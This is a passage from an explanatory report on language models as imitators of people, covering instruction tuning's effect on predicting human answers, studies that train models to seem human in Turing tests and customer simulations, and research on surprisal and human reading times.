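The human-like model predicts people much better, and no other pair of probabilities would give a lower loss. On a reasoning test, however, it would answer this question correctly only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the other model. A developer who rewards correct answers will therefore train the human-like model to stop giving the wrong answer, which it would otherwise give 40 per cent of the time.

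Pre-training teaches a model to predict human text, so the model has to allow for everything people might write, including their errors. This helps to explain why more pre-training compute improved the predictions of Ziems's base models. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because it teaches the model to concentrate on whichever answer earns the highest reward and neglect the others.

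Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the base models. On a question with two options, tuning neither helps nor hurts when people split about 76 to 24. Even the best models tended to do badly at predicting how people would rate jokes or how far they would agree with conspiracy theories and manipulative attitudes, often scoring worse than if they had predicted an even split across the options.

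The conflict is only partial. Across eight models, Hu's score correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. To predict that 40 per cent of people will make a particular mistake, a model needs to understand the puzzle and why the mistake is tempting. A more capable model may therefore be better equipped to imitate people, even if its training leads it to give the correct answer by default.

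### Training a model to seem human

Developers who want a model to imitate people can aim for human-likeness instead of correct answers. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) did this using transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. They had GPT-5 compare the human and machine players in 557 games and explain what distinguished them. From these explanations they derived 16 traits, such as making small typing errors and admitting ignorance, and weighted each by how well it separated people from machines. Keeping replies brief and casual received by far the largest weight.

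The weighted sum of these traits correctly identified whether a player was human 77 per cent of the time, while the original judges were right in 55 per cent of the same games. The team built the formula from those games, which gives it a slight advantage in this comparison. But it also separated people from machines fairly well in a set of medical conversations that were not used to build it.

Hasan and colleagues then generated conversations with several models, scored them, and trained seven models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. Nearly all the models became more human-like by this measure, and how much a model gained was not clearly related to its size. Before this training, GPT-4.1 had scored lower than its smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, but GPT-5 had scored higher than its smaller versions.

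The team asked 69 participants to play a doctor, chat with two simulated patients side by side, and say which seemed more human. One of the trained models, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, won 62 per cent of its comparisons, the same model without the training won 54 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini won 34 per cent. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two Qwen versions about one time in eleven. The training also made the model consistently brief, whereas people vary in how much they say.

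Other projects have found that small models trained on records of real people imitated people better than much larger assistants that were only prompted. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), models with at most 1 billion parameters imitated customers well after this training, while GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulated customer with 7 billion parameters. When judges explained why a model did not seem human, they cited a lack of human imperfection no more than about 12 per cent of the time for this model, compared with 94 to 99 per cent for Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao models. An AI detector rated messages from Naous's 1-billion-parameter model as 79 per cent likely to be human, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4o and 90 per cent for real people.

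These small models still depend on the compute used to pre-train them, but that is a tiny fraction of what the largest models use. For a narrow kind of imitation, a modest amount of the right data seems to help more than a very large increase in size.

Developers also have to decide what they mean by human-like. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn to produce text a judge cannot tell from a person's. It reports, as Pagan's team did, that matching what a person said and sounding like a person are different goals. *HumanLM* (2026) instead trains a model to match a user's views and emotions. When 111 people compared responses from three models with their own, this model's came closest 41 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

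### Reading times

The oldest evidence against larger models as imitators comes from studies of reading. People slow down at words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that word. Until about 2020, they mostly found that models with a lower loss also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against records of 181 people reading stories and 10 reading newspaper editorials. In all three families, each larger model predicted reading times worse than the next smaller one.

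Much of the error came from names and other nouns. A small model might give a politician's surname a probability of 1 per cent, while a large model trained on thousands of articles about the politician gives it 50 per cent. The surprisal falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so the large model predicts that readers will pass over the name quickly, but most readers know less about the politician and slow down.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models match people best after about two billion tokens of training and match them less well with further training. A person reading three or four words a second, day and night, would take about thirteen years to read that much, so the amount is at least on the scale of a human life. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language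 Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) adds that the mismatch is greatest for the rarest words, which large models learn to predict far too accurately. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that the effect remained when researchers trained models on text that excluded the test passages, so it was not simply a result of models having seen those passages before.

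Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that readers' eyes respond mainly to simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. A reader usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before that time is up. This often leaves too little time to work out the full meaning of the preceding text.

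Michaelov and Levy found that counts of single words and word pairs tracked the reading times of 470 people reading short passages better than counts of longer sequences did. They also followed ten models through training. The models usually fit reading times best when their predictions most resembled these simple counts, and the fit declined as the models learned to use more context.

A large model may still make the simpler predictions on the way to its final one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took predictions from models' middle layers as well as the last. With the right layer, larger models fit human reading data at least as well as smaller ones. Early layers best matched quick eye movements, and later layers best matched slower signals, such as a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. This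 fits Michaelov and Levy's account, because early layers have had less opportunity to combine a word with its context. It also means that large models fit poorly because of their final predictions, which training has made better than a human reader's.
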